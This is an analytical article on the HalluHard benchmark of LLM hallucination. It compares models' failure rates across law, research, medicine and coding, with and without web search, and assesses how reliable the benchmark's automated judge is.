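Without search, every model did much worse in research and medicine than in law. The averages below give equal weight to each of the 15 configurations that ran without search.

| Subject | Lowest rate (%) | Average (%) | Highest rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 (GPT-5.2 thinking) | 55.5 | 77.3 (GPT-5-nano) |
| Research | 75.3 (GPT-5.2 thinking) | 88.2 | 96.9 (GPT-5-nano) |
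| Medicine | 72.7 (GPT-5.2) | 87.8 | 95.7 (Claude Haiku 4.5) |
| Coding | 25.7 (Claude Opus 4.5) | 50.3 | 74.6 (DeepSeek Reasoner) |

The gap between the law and research rates ranges from 20 points for GPT-5-nano to 42 for GPT-5.2 thinking. GPT-5-nano, the weakest model in law, did almost as well there as the strongest model did in research. The research and medicine rates are much closer, within 4 points of each other for 14 of the 15 configurations.

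Fan and colleagues propose that models know some kinds of information better because it appears more often on the web. They tested a related idea with a separate set of short questions, but they did not run an experiment to find out why rates differed between the subjects. Their choice of papers and guidelines may also have contributed, but they report no results that show how much.

### The ranking in each subject

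The next table shows where six of the 15 configurations placed in each subject, with 1 for the lowest hallucination rate.

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 3 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 8 | 11 | 12 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 9 | 7 (tied) | 7 | 15 |

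The same four configurations fill the top four places in law, research and coding. In medicine, GPT-5 thinking comes third and Gemini 3 Pro drops to fifth. The shortlist of models to consider is therefore similar in every subject, but the order changes.

DeepSeek Reasoner's results varied the most between domains, which a single average hides. Its hallucination rate was lower than that of GPT-5 without thinking in research and medicine, but 24 points higher in coding.

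A model's rank means less in research and medicine than in coding, because the rates are closer together. In research, third and tenth place are 6.7 points apart, compared with 27 points in coding.

### Coding has a different unit

The average rates for law (55.5%) and coding (50.3%) can't be compared directly, because the law rate is measured per claim and the coding rate per response.

Opus 4.5 failed on 44.8% of claims in law and 25.7% of responses in coding. If the judge had scored whole responses in law too, the law rate would have been at least about 45%, and probably far higher.

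A coding response can contain dozens of imports, function calls and parameters. If each response had 20 of these, and each item had an independent 1.5% chance of being wrong, about 26% of responses would contain at least one error. Counting errors per response therefore makes coding rates higher than counting them per item would, so it does not explain why coding rates are low.

Coding responses also don't need supporting sources, so some of the difference between coding and the other subjects comes from the task itself, though the published rates don't show how much.

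### Titles and contents

Fan and colleagues found that content failures were far more common than reference failures in every subject. They hypothesize that this reflects what appears online, where many pages repeat a paper's title but its detailed findings may appear only in the full text. They suggest the same for code, where function names are common but exact descriptions of what the functions do are rarer. In coding, wrong function calls did outnumber wrong imports and installation commands.

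Part of the difference between the two failure types comes from the scoring rules, because every reference failure also counts as a content failure. The figures for research without search make it possible to separate them approximately:

| Model | Reference failures (%) | Content failures (%) | Real source, unsupported content (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 28.1 | 73.8 | about 46 |
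| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 | about 45 |

The last column is the content rate minus the reference rate. For Opus 4.5, claims that misdescribe a real source are only slightly more common than claims with a bad reference (45% against 39%). "Far more common" fairly describes the raw rates but overstates this difference.

Some evidence still supports the hypothesis. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 thinking often identified a suitable paper but did not report its contents accurately. About 61% of Opus 4.5's claims cited a real source correctly, but roughly three quarters of those claims attributed something to the source that it did not fully support. For GPT-5.2 thinking, the share was a little under two thirds.

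The same idea could explain why law was easier, although Fan and colleagues don't apply it there. Judges quote earlier rulings, and textbooks explain the important ones. For example, the seed question about the mechanic's trip to see his mother depends on a standard exception to the rule against hearsay, which any textbook on evidence covers. Web pages are less likely to repeat a particular result from a physics preprint or one recommendation from a long clinical guideline.

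Nobody has directly tested whether HalluHard failure rates fall as a source's contents appear more often in training text, which would require estimating that frequency for each source. The results with search offer some indirect support, since Opus 4.5's rates in law, research and medicine were all between 29% and 33%. If research and medicine were just harder subjects, they should have stayed harder with search. However, GPT-5.2 thinking still had a gap of at least 13 points between law and the other two, so access to sources may not fully explain the differences.

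### Obscure papers

One possible explanation for the high hallucination rates in research is that half of the papers are obscure, with 5 to 30 citations each, while the famous half have more than 1,000 each.

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) provides outside evidence that citation counts matter. Niimi asked GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, for five recent papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Only 15 were completely correct, 68 matched a real paper but had some details wrong, and 17 matched no known paper.

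The more citations a paper had, the more accurately the model reproduced its details (the correlation between accuracy and log citation count was 0.75). Niimi estimates that the model starts to recall details rather than guess them at around 90 citations, and typically reproduces them almost perfectly at around 1,200. HalluHard's obscure papers have well under 90 citations, and its famous papers start at just under 1,200.

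However, models can also get references to famous papers wrong. GPT-4.1 got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts, but only began to get co-authors and journal names right at around 1,000 citations. Among the partly wrong references, citation count was essentially unrelated to whether the year was right. In one reference, which HalluHard's judge would fail, the model gave the correct title and first author for a paper with more than 12,000 citations, but the wrong year, publication and page numbers.

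These findings apply only partly to HalluHard. Niimi tested bibliographic details in a single field and did not check whether the model could describe the papers' contents. On HalluHard, a model can also answer a question based on an obscure paper by citing a famous one.

Fan and colleagues don't give separate rates for the two halves, but simple arithmetic limits how much the obscure papers can explain. Suppose that Opus 4.5 failed on every claim in the obscure half, and that each half supplied the same number of claims. Its overall research rate was 84.0%, so its rate in the famous half would still have to be 68%:

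(100 + 68) ÷ 2 = 84

That is 23 points above its law rate. By the same calculation, all 15 configurations did worse on the famous half than on law. The obscure papers may well have raised the research rates, but they can't alone explain the gap with law.

### Older guidelines

The medical questions come from guidelines published before 2023, and the guidelines' age might matter because medical advice changes. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) lists rapid changes in medical information among the particular difficulties models face in medicine.

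On HalluHard, a claim that was once correct could fail if a health body revised a guideline after a model had learned the old version. The model might accurately describe the old advice and cite the guideline by name, while the judge finds only the new text online.

Revisions to medical guidelines probably cause some hallucinations, but they are unlikely to be the main cause. Published research papers rarely change in the same way, and the research rates are just as high. Newer training text doesn't seem to help reliably either. Opus 4.5's training text runs to May 2025, eight months later than GPT-5's, yet GPT-5 thinking had a slightly lower rate in medicine (83.8% against 85.6%). Fan and colleagues don't compare guidelines that have changed with ones that haven't, so the effect of revisions is unknown.

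### Obscure facts and invented ones

High rates on HalluHard could mean that models make things up freely, or that they try to answer hard questions and get details wrong. Fan and colleagues looked into this with 350 short questions on arts, geography, history, research and science, which the models could decline to answer.

For arts and research, the researchers wrote 50 questions about invented items and 50 about real but obscure ones. The obscure papers had fewer than 50 citations, and the obscure artworks were by lesser-known artists who had shown them in local galleries. Both sets used the same templates, such as asking who wrote a paper or which journal published it, so any difference in the answers should come from the items rather than the wording.

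One question is about who wrote "Nonlinear Topological Modes in Thermoelastic Metamaterials", a paper that doesn't exist. Another is about the DOI (a permanent identification code) of a real paper with six citations, on people who donated blood plasma after having COVID-19.

Models were more likely to decline questions about invented items and to guess at questions about real but obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that models abstain on an invented title because it leaves no trace in the training text. An obscure title may have left a few traces that prompt a guess without providing enough information to get it right. Kalai and colleagues had already argued that training rewards such guessing, because a guess is sometimes right and "I don't know" earns no credit.

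The experiment shows the difference in behavior well, but the explanation is still a hypothesis because Fan and colleagues did not measure how many traces each item had left. Some of the questions are also nearly impossible to answer from memory. Niimi found that volume and page numbers were unreliable even for well-known papers, so a model has very little chance of recalling the DOI of a paper with six citations. Declining would be the sensible response to most such questions, whether or not the paper exists.

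Fan and colleagues also conclude that hallucination does not seem to depend on the field. If so, the gap between law and research on HalluHard would come more from how obscure the required details are than from the subjects themselves. The experiment is only weak evidence for this because it has no questions on law, medicine or coding. Its geography, history and science questions also mix extremely obscure facts with invented ones, such as the elevation of the nonexistent Mount Everbriar, so they don't allow a clean comparison between fields.

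### Python and the other languages

Coding offers another way to look at rarity, because far more people use Python than Elixir or Scala. These are the rates without search for eight of the 15 configurations, in percent of responses:

| Model | Python | R | Scala | Elixir |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20.0 | 30.0 | 29.3 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.3 | 21.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 30.0 | 29.3 | 34.0 | 35.0 |
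| GPT-5.2 | 22.7 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 44.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.3 | 40.0 | 40.7 | 34.7 |
| GPT-5 | 28.7 | 47.3 | 63.3 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 48.7 | 60.0 | 80.0 | 82.7 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 59.7 | 72.0 | 81.3 | 85.3 |

Fan and colleagues write that all models hallucinated least in Python, which they see as possible further evidence that models struggle with rarer knowledge. The claim about Python is nearly right, but GPT-5.2 thinking did very slightly better in R, and Gemini 3 Pro had the same rate in Python and R.

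The pattern is clearest for DeepSeek Chat, whose rate was 48.7% in Python and 82.7% in Elixir. It more or less disappears for Opus 4.5, whose rate was only 3.3 points higher in Elixir than in Python, a difference of about five responses if the questions are evenly divided between the languages. Opus 4.5 had its highest rate in R, and Sonnet 4.5 also had a higher rate in R than in Elixir. Rarity seems to matter a lot for some models, but Elixir somehow raised the rates of Anthropic's larger models much less.

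Python may also have an advantage because its public package collection is enormous, so a guessed package name is more likely to be real. This can explain only part of the advantage, since most coding errors involve function calls.

### What happened over three turns

Hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on in law, research and medicine, but fell in coding. The Decoder reports that the rise affected every model tested.

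Fan and colleagues attribute the rise to models building on their own earlier mistakes. In coding, they observe that questions tend to narrow, for example from a request to build something to a question about one function or special case, which gives models less opportunity to make things up. Later responses may also be shorter, which would lower a per-response rate even if each line of code were no more reliable.

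To support their account of the rise, the researchers counted how many wrong references from the first turn came up again later. They did this only for research questions.

| Model | Wrong references in turn 1 | Repeated later | Share repeated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 166 | 34 | 20.5 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking | 152 | 19 | 12.5 |
| GPT-5 thinking | 223 | 21 | 9.4 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 331 | 21 | 6.3 |
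| GPT-5 | 299 | 16 | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 256 | 10 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 433 | 16 | 3.7 |

Across the seven configurations, 137 of 1,860 wrong references (about 7%) appeared again, so some errors do persist, as one would expect if models build on their mistakes. The judge checks up to 1,000 claims from the second and third turns of each model's research conversations. If each repeated reference supported one of those claims, repetition would account for only about 1% of them for Opus 4.5 and 3.4% for GPT-5.2. This count would miss any new mistakes that an earlier one led to without the same reference appearing again.

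A repeated reference also doesn't show that the earlier answer caused the later one. All three questions in a conversation cover related topics, so a model that produced a false reference once might produce it again even without access to its first answer. It would help to know how often models repeated correct references. If they repeated those just as often, the table might only show that GPT-5.2 tends to reuse sources.

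The follow-up questions are another possible cause of the rise. In law, for instance, they have to be specific, and answers to more specific questions need finer details, which models get wrong more often. Fan and colleagues use a change in the questions to explain why coding rates fell, and a change in the opposite direction could explain some of the rise elsewhere.

### Do models build on their own mistakes?

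Controlled experiments show that a model's earlier errors can make later ones more likely. Fan and colleagues cite *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) for this idea. Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a list of words, each with a number attached. In every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with a prepared history containing a chosen share of errors.

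Varying the share of errors planted in the conversation history separates the effect of mistakes from the effect of conversation length. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, and it fell further as the share of planted errors rose. Very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 handled a long, correct history almost perfectly but still got worse when it contained errors.

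Thinking removed the effect in the Qwen3 models that Sinha and colleagues tested, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In HalluHard, however, thinking was associated with a smaller share of repeated references for GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek but a larger one for GPT-5. Keeping a running total over 100 turns is also very different from citing papers over three.

Thinking does not always solve the problem in other tasks either. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed solutions to a problem and told them to check each one before writing their own. On hard math competition problems from 2024, one failed solution cut the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, from 51.9% to 17.5%. GPT-5's accuracy barely changed, and Gemini 3 Pro's did not change. On the 2025 problems, GPT-5 lost about 6 points and Gemini 3 Pro about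 4. Strong models may therefore be much less affected, which matters for a leaderboard that includes both strong and weak models.

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found larger effects in GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Wrong answers in the conversation reduced performance by 38% in math and 40% in coding. In smaller open-weight models, performance fell further as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

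If earlier mistakes hurt later code, HalluHard's coding rates should have risen over the three turns too. They fell, so the narrower questions or shorter responses must have more than offset any such harm. Changes in the questions can evidently have a large effect on the rates, and in law, research and medicine nobody has separated that effect from the effect of earlier errors. Researchers could do so by giving a model the same follow-up question twice, once after its own flawed answer and once after a corrected version.

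## What did web search change?

Fan and colleagues ran two models with and without search. Search halved the average hallucination rate of Opus 4.5 and lowered that of GPT-5.2 thinking by just over a quarter. The rates below are in percent, and the changes are in percentage points.

| Subject | Opus 4.5 without search | Opus 4.5 with search | Change | GPT-5.2 thinking without search | GPT-5.2 thinking with search | Change |
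|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | −11.8 | 33.5 | 35.6 | +2.1 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | −54.4 | 75.3 | 52.6 | −22.7 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | −56.4 | 74.0 | 48.8 | −25.2 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | +3.3 | 32.2 | 15.8 | −16.4 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | −29.8 | 53.8 | 38.2 | −15.6 |

Nearly all of Opus 4.5's improvement came from research and medicine. If only those two rates had changed, its average would still have fallen to 32.3%. Someone who uses the model mainly for law would see a much smaller benefit, about a quarter fewer failed claims, and a coding user would see none.

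Research and medicine had the most room to improve because their rates were highest to begin with, but this explains only part of the difference, since the relative reductions varied too. Search removed about 65% of Opus's failures in research and medicine but 26% in law. For GPT-5.2 thinking, the largest relative reduction was in coding, where the rate roughly halved.

In two of the eight comparisons, models did slightly worse with web search: Opus 4.5 in coding and GPT-5.2 thinking in law.

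Search also reversed the order of the two models in every subject. Without search, Opus 4.5 had the lower rate only in coding, but with search it had the lower rate in every subject except coding.

### Coding and law

The coding results by language, in percent of responses, show how differently search affected the two models:

| Language | Opus 4.5 without search | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 thinking without search | GPT-5.2 thinking with search |
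|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 20.0 | 22.0 | 30.0 | 11.3 |
| R | 30.0 | 30.0 | 29.3 | 18.0 |
| Scala | 29.3 | 32.0 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| Elixir | 23.3 | 32.0 | 35.0 | 18.0 |

Web search improved GPT-5.2 thinking's results in every programming language, but it didn't improve Opus 4.5's in any. Opus 4.5 failed on about 20 more responses out of 600 with search than without. If each language has 150 responses, Elixir accounted for 13 of those 20. A difference this small may be chance, but a benefit as large as GPT-5.2 thinking's should have been visible.

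Fan and colleagues don't explain the contrast. Opus may have rarely searched when it wrote code. The Decoder describes the search function in these tests as "agentic", which generally means that the model decides when to search, so it can answer from memory even when search is available. *CIVI* (2026), a study of ten models answering questions about civic information, attributes 34.5% of their errors to cases where the model did not search. The HalluHard paper doesn't report how often either model searched, so this explanation is a guess for Opus.

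In law, the increase for GPT-5.2 thinking was roughly 30 more failed claims out of nearly 1,500. More reasoning effort seems to have helped it more than search did, since its rate in law without search was 25.7% at high effort.

Search may have had less to add in law if the models already knew more of the material. But about a third of the legal claims still failed with search, so there was still much to improve. It is unclear whether these failures were mostly wrong citations or misdescribed cases, because Fan and colleagues give that breakdown only for research.

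### Real sources, unsupported claims

For research questions, search removed most of both models' reference failures but reduced their content failures by very different amounts.

| Model | Reference failures (%) | Content failures (%) | Real source, unsupported content (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 without search | 38.6 | 83.9 | about 45 |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 29.5 | about 23 |
| GPT-5.2 thinking without search | 28.1 | 73.8 | about 46 |
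| GPT-5.2 thinking with search | 6.4 | 51.6 | about 45 |

The last column is again the content rate minus the reference rate, a calculation that Fan and colleagues did not publish.

The subtraction assumes that every reference failure also counts as a content failure. The judge's instructions for law include this rule, but the paper doesn't print the instructions for research and describes them only as similar. The figures fit the assumption well for Opus 4.5, whose content failure rates are within 0.1 points of its overall hallucination rates. For GPT-5.2 thinking, the gap is 1.5 points without search and 1.0 with it.

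A claim counts as a hallucination if it fails either check, so subtracting the reference rate from the overall rate should also give the share of claims that fail on content alone, without relying on the assumption. The results are almost the same as in the first calculation, with the share falling from 45.4% to 22.6% for Opus and from 47.2% to 46.2% for GPT-5.2 thinking.

With search, both models nearly always cited sources that exist. Opus also made far fewer unsupported claims about real sources, while GPT-5.2 thinking made about as many as it did without search.

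The flat figure for GPT-5.2 thinking understates its progress, because with search it cited many more real sources, which gave it more chances to misdescribe one. About 72% of its claims had a correct reference without search, and 94% did with it. Among claims with a correct reference, the share with unsupported content fell from roughly 64% to 48%. For Opus, that share fell from 74% to 24%.

With web search, Opus's reference failures fell by 82% and its content failures by 65%. In percentage points, content failures fell more, by 54 points compared with 32 for reference failures. The Decoder's report that search mainly reduced reference errors, and that Opus's content errors "fell much less", is therefore right only in relative terms. That description fits GPT-5.2 thinking better, because its content failures fell by only 30% while its reference failures fell by 77%.

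OpenAI's GPT-4, an older model, showed a similar pattern in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), which tested it with and without a system that retrieves documents. Retrieval raised the share of links that led to a valid page from 69% to 99%. The share of statements supported by at least one cited source rose from 42% to 69%, which left nearly a third unsupported.

### Papers and encyclopedias

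Fan and colleagues offer two explanations for the content failures that remained in research. First, many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the tested models could not open directly from the links they found. A model might see a paper's title and abstract, cite it, and fill in the details from memory. HalluHard's judge can open PDFs, so it may check a claim against text that the model never saw.

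This limit applied to both models, so it can't by itself explain why GPT-5.2 thinking had so many more content failures than Opus. Fan and colleagues think the difference is likely due to the sources the models chose. Opus cited considerably more encyclopedic sources, while GPT more often retrieved research papers.

If this explanation is right, some of Opus's advantage comes from citing sources that are easier to read and check. For example, one seed question is about how survival analysis deals with censored observations. An encyclopedia article explains this in plain text on a web page, but a methods paper may explain it in the middle of a long PDF, which the model can't open. The judge, which reads only selected excerpts, may also miss the passage.

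The effect could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that both models failed on content for 20% of claims that cite encyclopedic pages and 60% of claims that cite papers. Opus's content failure rate of 29.5% would then mean that about 24% of its claims cited papers, and GPT's rate of 51.6% would mean that about 79% did. The whole gap would come from their choice of sources. Fan and colleagues don't publish the actual mix or the failure rates for each type of source, so readers can't tell how much of the gap this explains.

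HalluHard gives no extra credit for citing a more authoritative source. A model can reasonably cite a readable one, since an encyclopedia article that supports a claim lets readers check it and is more useful than a paper that doesn't support it. But a researcher who needs the original study may prefer a model that finds papers, even if its summaries need more checking.

Some outside evidence suggests that seeing more of a source matters. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026) tested a very small model, with four billion parameters, that writes reports with citations. Showing the model more of each retrieved source raised the share of cited claims with support from 45% to 58%. When the system supplied the correct sources instead, showing more text raised the share from 37% to 58%, so having the correct sources made no difference to support once the model saw more text. This fits the PDF explanation,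 though 42% of the cited claims still lacked support, and a much larger model might make better use of the text.

A model's choice of sources can also depend on which ones it can access. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots with search about stories the BBC had just published. Grok 4, from xAI, attributed its answers to BBC articles 28.5% of the time. GPT-5 did so 0.2% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The researchers suspect that the differences are partly due to the BBC's restrictions on automated access and how closely each company follows them. The difference between Claude and GPT on HalluHard might have a similar cause, in which case it would be weak evidence of how well either model judges sources.

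Suzgun and colleagues' software could not trace Gemini's links to the underlying pages, the same problem that kept Gemini with search out of HalluHard.

### Do models fail at finding sources or at reading them?

The closest outside comparison is *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at the consulting firm PwC. The researchers had 14 models search the web and write cited reports on research queries drawn from a set of 130. Software extracted each citation and fetched the page, and a language model judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim.

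The next table compares their results for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to HalluHard's research results with web search. The HalluHard row is 100% minus the content failure rate.

| Measure | Opus 4.5 (%) | GPT-5.2 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Onweller and colleagues: link works | 98.7 | 98.3 |
| Onweller and colleagues: page is relevant | 95.7 | 92.3 |
| Onweller and colleagues: page supports the claim | 76.8 | 58.8 |
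| HalluHard: source supports the claim | 70.5 | 48.4 |

In both studies, the two models nearly always cited a real page, and Opus was more likely to cite one that supported the claim, by 18 points in one study and 22 in the other. This close agreement makes it less likely that Opus's advantage is specific to HalluHard's questions or judge. It doesn't rule out the source-choice explanation, because Onweller and colleagues don't separate encyclopedias from papers either.

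The absolute figures need some caution. If a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to every earlier uncited sentence in that passage, so some sentences may have failed against a source the model did not mean to cite for them. The researchers calibrated the judge by reviewing only 50 to 100 of its verdicts by hand.

HalluHard's ranking without web search may not predict results with search. In their results with search, 68.9% of Claude Haiku 4.5's claims were supported, compared with 51.8% for the larger Sonnet 4.5. But on HalluHard without search, Haiku's hallucination rate was 14 points higher than Sonnet's.

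Suzgun and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion about where models go wrong. They wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions from same-day BBC reports in six languages over two weeks in February 2026. The six chatbots they tested made 1,497 errors, which three language models sorted by cause. In 38.8% of them, the chatbot failed to find relevant material. In another 32.7%, it found a related source that gave different details. Only 3.3% came from finding the right source and misreading it.

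In other tests, too, many errors came from failing to find the right source. *CIVI* attributes 37.6% of errors to searches that failed to find the right page, separate from those where the model did not search. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), missing documents accounted for 51.6% to 64.1% of errors in five of six search systems.

The results appear to conflict mostly because the tests count different things as errors. One BBC article in Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant seafarers, while English-language sources put the figure at 10–12%. A chatbot that found the English sources and answered 10–12% was wrong on the news test, but the same answer would pass on HalluHard because the cited source supports it. Fan and colleagues deliberately treat bad search results as a separate problem from hallucination, so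 HalluHard largely excludes the most common errors on the news test.

The news test gives a model little opportunity to add unsupported details, because it only has to choose one of five options. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options for one day's questions, accuracy fell from 87% to about 70%. HalluHard's answers are long, and each added detail is another claim that the source may not support. A model can therefore be good at finding a fact on a page and still be unreliable when it writes several paragraphs based on that page.

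In the news test, as in HalluHard, search helped most when a model didn't already know the answer. On questions from the BBC's US and Canada service, turning search off lowered accuracy by 31 to 46 points, depending on the chatbot. The events happened after the models' training ended, so memory was of limited use. HalluHard's research and medical questions draw on older documents, but the details are obscure enough that the models often got them wrong without search.

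### When more searching makes things worse

Search can also give a model more material than it handles well. Onweller and colleagues varied the limit on how many tool calls, such as web searches, two newer models could make before writing a report. For GPT-5.4, the share of claims with support fell from 78.6% with a limit of 2 calls to 45.9% with 10 and 16.7% with 150. For Claude Opus 4.6, it fell from 80.0% with 2 calls to 57.9% with 150. The links still worked and the pages were relevant more than 92% of the time, so the models were finding suitable pages but describing them less accurately.

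Onweller and colleagues suggest that models mix up facts when they combine many sources. This could matter for HalluHard, which used each company's default search settings. If GPT-5.2 thinking searched much more than Opus 4.5, that alone might have raised its content failure rate.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced such errors inside three open-source "deep research" systems, in which several language-model components search, take notes and write a long report. They used 20 research tasks and checked up to 10 sentences from each component per task. Components that summarized or quoted one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, a component that summarized all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62.0% of sentences.

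In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports came from the component that assembles the report. Only about 31% of that component's errors were statements without support in its input. The rest were citation mistakes, such as leaving out one of the sources a sentence relied on. HalluHard would count both as content failures if the cited source did not fully support the claim. Some of the failures that remain with search may therefore be claims that the model found on one page but cited to another.

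Results from Hirsch and colleagues suggest that some of the remaining failures may be fixable without a better model. They told the report-writing component to avoid uncited information, and separately gave it the original excerpts instead of another component's notes. These changes led to a 5% increase in the share of claims supported by their citations, with no loss in report quality. However, the systems they tested differ from the built-in search that HalluHard tested, and the automated checker matched human verdicts on only 76% of 50 sentences.

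## How far can the rates and the ranking be trusted?

The gap between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 thinking, both with search, is too large to be due to chance, but some of the models without search are too close to rank. The rates are less certain than the order because they depend on how strict the judge is. Fan and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones in research and law, but report no such check for medicine or coding.

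### How often people agreed with the judge

In the research domain, two annotators separately reviewed ten answers. They listed the claims in each answer and judged whether each claim's reference and content were correct.

The automated system listed 128 claims, including all 120 that both annotators had found. Of the other eight, seven were valid claims that at least one annotator had overlooked, and one was a mistake.

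For the claims that everyone had found, the judge agreed with the annotators on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of content verdicts. The annotators agreed with each other on 92.5% of content verdicts, a difference of about five or six claims in 120. That is a good result for the judge, but the sample was only ten answers, so the true difference could easily be larger or smaller.

Most of the annotators' disagreements about references involved citations that gave only an author and a year. One annotator would accept a plausible paper as the one cited, while the other found that it did not really address the topic. Both rejected the content of these claims, so the claims would have counted as hallucinations either way.

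Fan and colleagues drew 100 judged claims at random from the law domain and asked one person to look up the sources. This annotator agreed with the judge on 94% of references and 86% of content verdicts. With so few claims, the 95% confidence interval for the content figure runs from about 78% to 91%. The annotator could also see the judge's verdicts, which may have raised agreement a little.

An agreement rate of 86% is close to what two people might achieve. In *GANDR* (2026), a study of legal answers, two law-trained annotators checked whether citations supported claims and gave exactly the same verdict on 88.5% of the claims. Their task was somewhat harder because they chose from four categories and could not see the automated verdict.

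The research result probably applies fairly well to medicine, since the judge and its instructions are similar. It is much weaker evidence about coding, where the judge reads whole responses and a single false alarm can fail a response. If each response contained 20 correct imports and function calls, and the judge wrongly flagged 1% of such items, about 18% of flawless responses would fail. For GPT-5.2 thinking with search, false alarms can't affect more than 15.8% of responses, because no more than that failed, but there is no comparably low limit for the weaker models.

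### Too strict and too lenient

The judge sometimes disagreed with the human annotators because it was stricter. It rejected a citation of a physics article because the final page number was off by one, and it rejected teaching advice because the sample questions do not appear in Carol Dweck's book. The annotators accepted both.

In both cases the judge followed its instructions, so a better judge with the same instructions would also reject these claims. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) uses a more forgiving rule, under which a citation to a real work still counts as real if the year or journal is wrong.

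Other rejections were mistakes. One legal answer cited *Chapa v. U.S. Department of Justice*, a federal appeals court decision, by its volume and page in the law reports. The automated judge found the opinion online but could not confirm those numbers, so it rejected the reference. The human annotator found the case at the cited volume and page. Wrong verdicts on legal references most often happened because the search returned too little evidence.

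The benchmark's judge was too lenient with a citation of a trademark case about "Fish-Fri", a product made by the food company Zatarain's. A tested model had cited the case for a general rule about when a pun merely describes a product. The judge accepted the citation because the court had treated the phonetic spelling as descriptive, but the annotator rejected it because the court had not set out any broader rule about puns or double meanings.

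Fan and colleagues don't report how many of the judge's errors went in each direction. Opus 4.5 with search had a hallucination rate of 33.0% in law. If the judge was wrong on 14% of those claims and every error was a wrongful rejection, the true rate would be about 19%. If every error was a wrongful acceptance, it would be about 47%. The examples include both kinds of error, so the true rate should be well inside that range.

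Strictness about citation details could have raised the hallucination rates on research questions with search by at most about 7 points, because only about 7% of claims had a failed reference. The effect could be much larger without search, where 38.6% of Opus's claims had one.

### Would another judge give the same rates?

Fan and colleagues tried two other judges on the research claims: SAFE, which reads only search snippets, and an OpenAI model that did its own web searches. Both performed reasonably well. HalluHard's judge agreed most closely with the annotators on content, while the OpenAI model did slightly better on references.

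HalluHard's judge had an advantage over SAFE partly because it read full texts. In half of the cases where it was right about content and SAFE was wrong, SAFE had too little of the source to judge from. In the other half, the two judges differed in how closely they required the wording to match.

HalluHard's judge also compares well with the one in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), a study of another benchmark with long answers. In that study, researchers and the automated judge agreed on whether the sources fully supported a claim for only 69% of claims. Leaving out one system whose claims were hard to interpret raised agreement to 75%. In 85% of the disagreements, the judge accepted a claim that the researchers rejected.

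Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) found the opposite tendency in *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* They tested eight language models as judges, including GPT-5-mini, which HalluHard's judge runs on. They took a long report on 25 varied topics and altered about 60% of its claims, for example by changing a date or swapping in an irrelevant source. A person reviewed the correct verdict for each of the resulting 624 pairs of claims and citations.

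GPT-5-mini was the best of the eight judges at recognizing whether a source was relevant. The differences between the judges in assessing whether a source supported a claim were within the margin of error. The judges rejected at least about 86% of even the most subtly altered claims. Their main weakness was rejecting claims that the source did support. The published accuracy figures imply that GPT-5-mini rejected about a third of supported claims but accepted only about 5% of unsupported ones.

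HalluHard's judge probably doesn't reject as many as a third of supported claims. If it did, even a model whose claims were all supported could pass on only about 67% of them, yet Opus 4.5 with search passed on about 70% of claims in research and medicine. Some claims pass because the judge can't open a page, but it would take quite a few of those to explain Opus 4.5's pass rate. The two set-ups also differ, since HalluHard's judge can search several times for each claim.

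Leung and colleagues also show that judges can differ widely on identical material. Across the relevance and support checks, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 49.2% of the pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted 28.4%. Similarly, *GSAR* (2026), which describes another system for checking claims against evidence, reports that acceptance rates calibrated with one judge did not carry over to others. HalluHard's 30.2% therefore depends on the judge it used, and a different one could plausibly move it by several points or more.

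### Could judge errors change the order?

Comparing two models is safer than relying on either rate, provided that the judge makes the same kinds of errors for both. Suppose that it wrongly rejects a share *a* of supported claims and wrongly accepts a share *b* of unsupported ones. If the true hallucination rate is *t*, then:

Measured rate = *a* + (1 − *a* − *b*) × *t*

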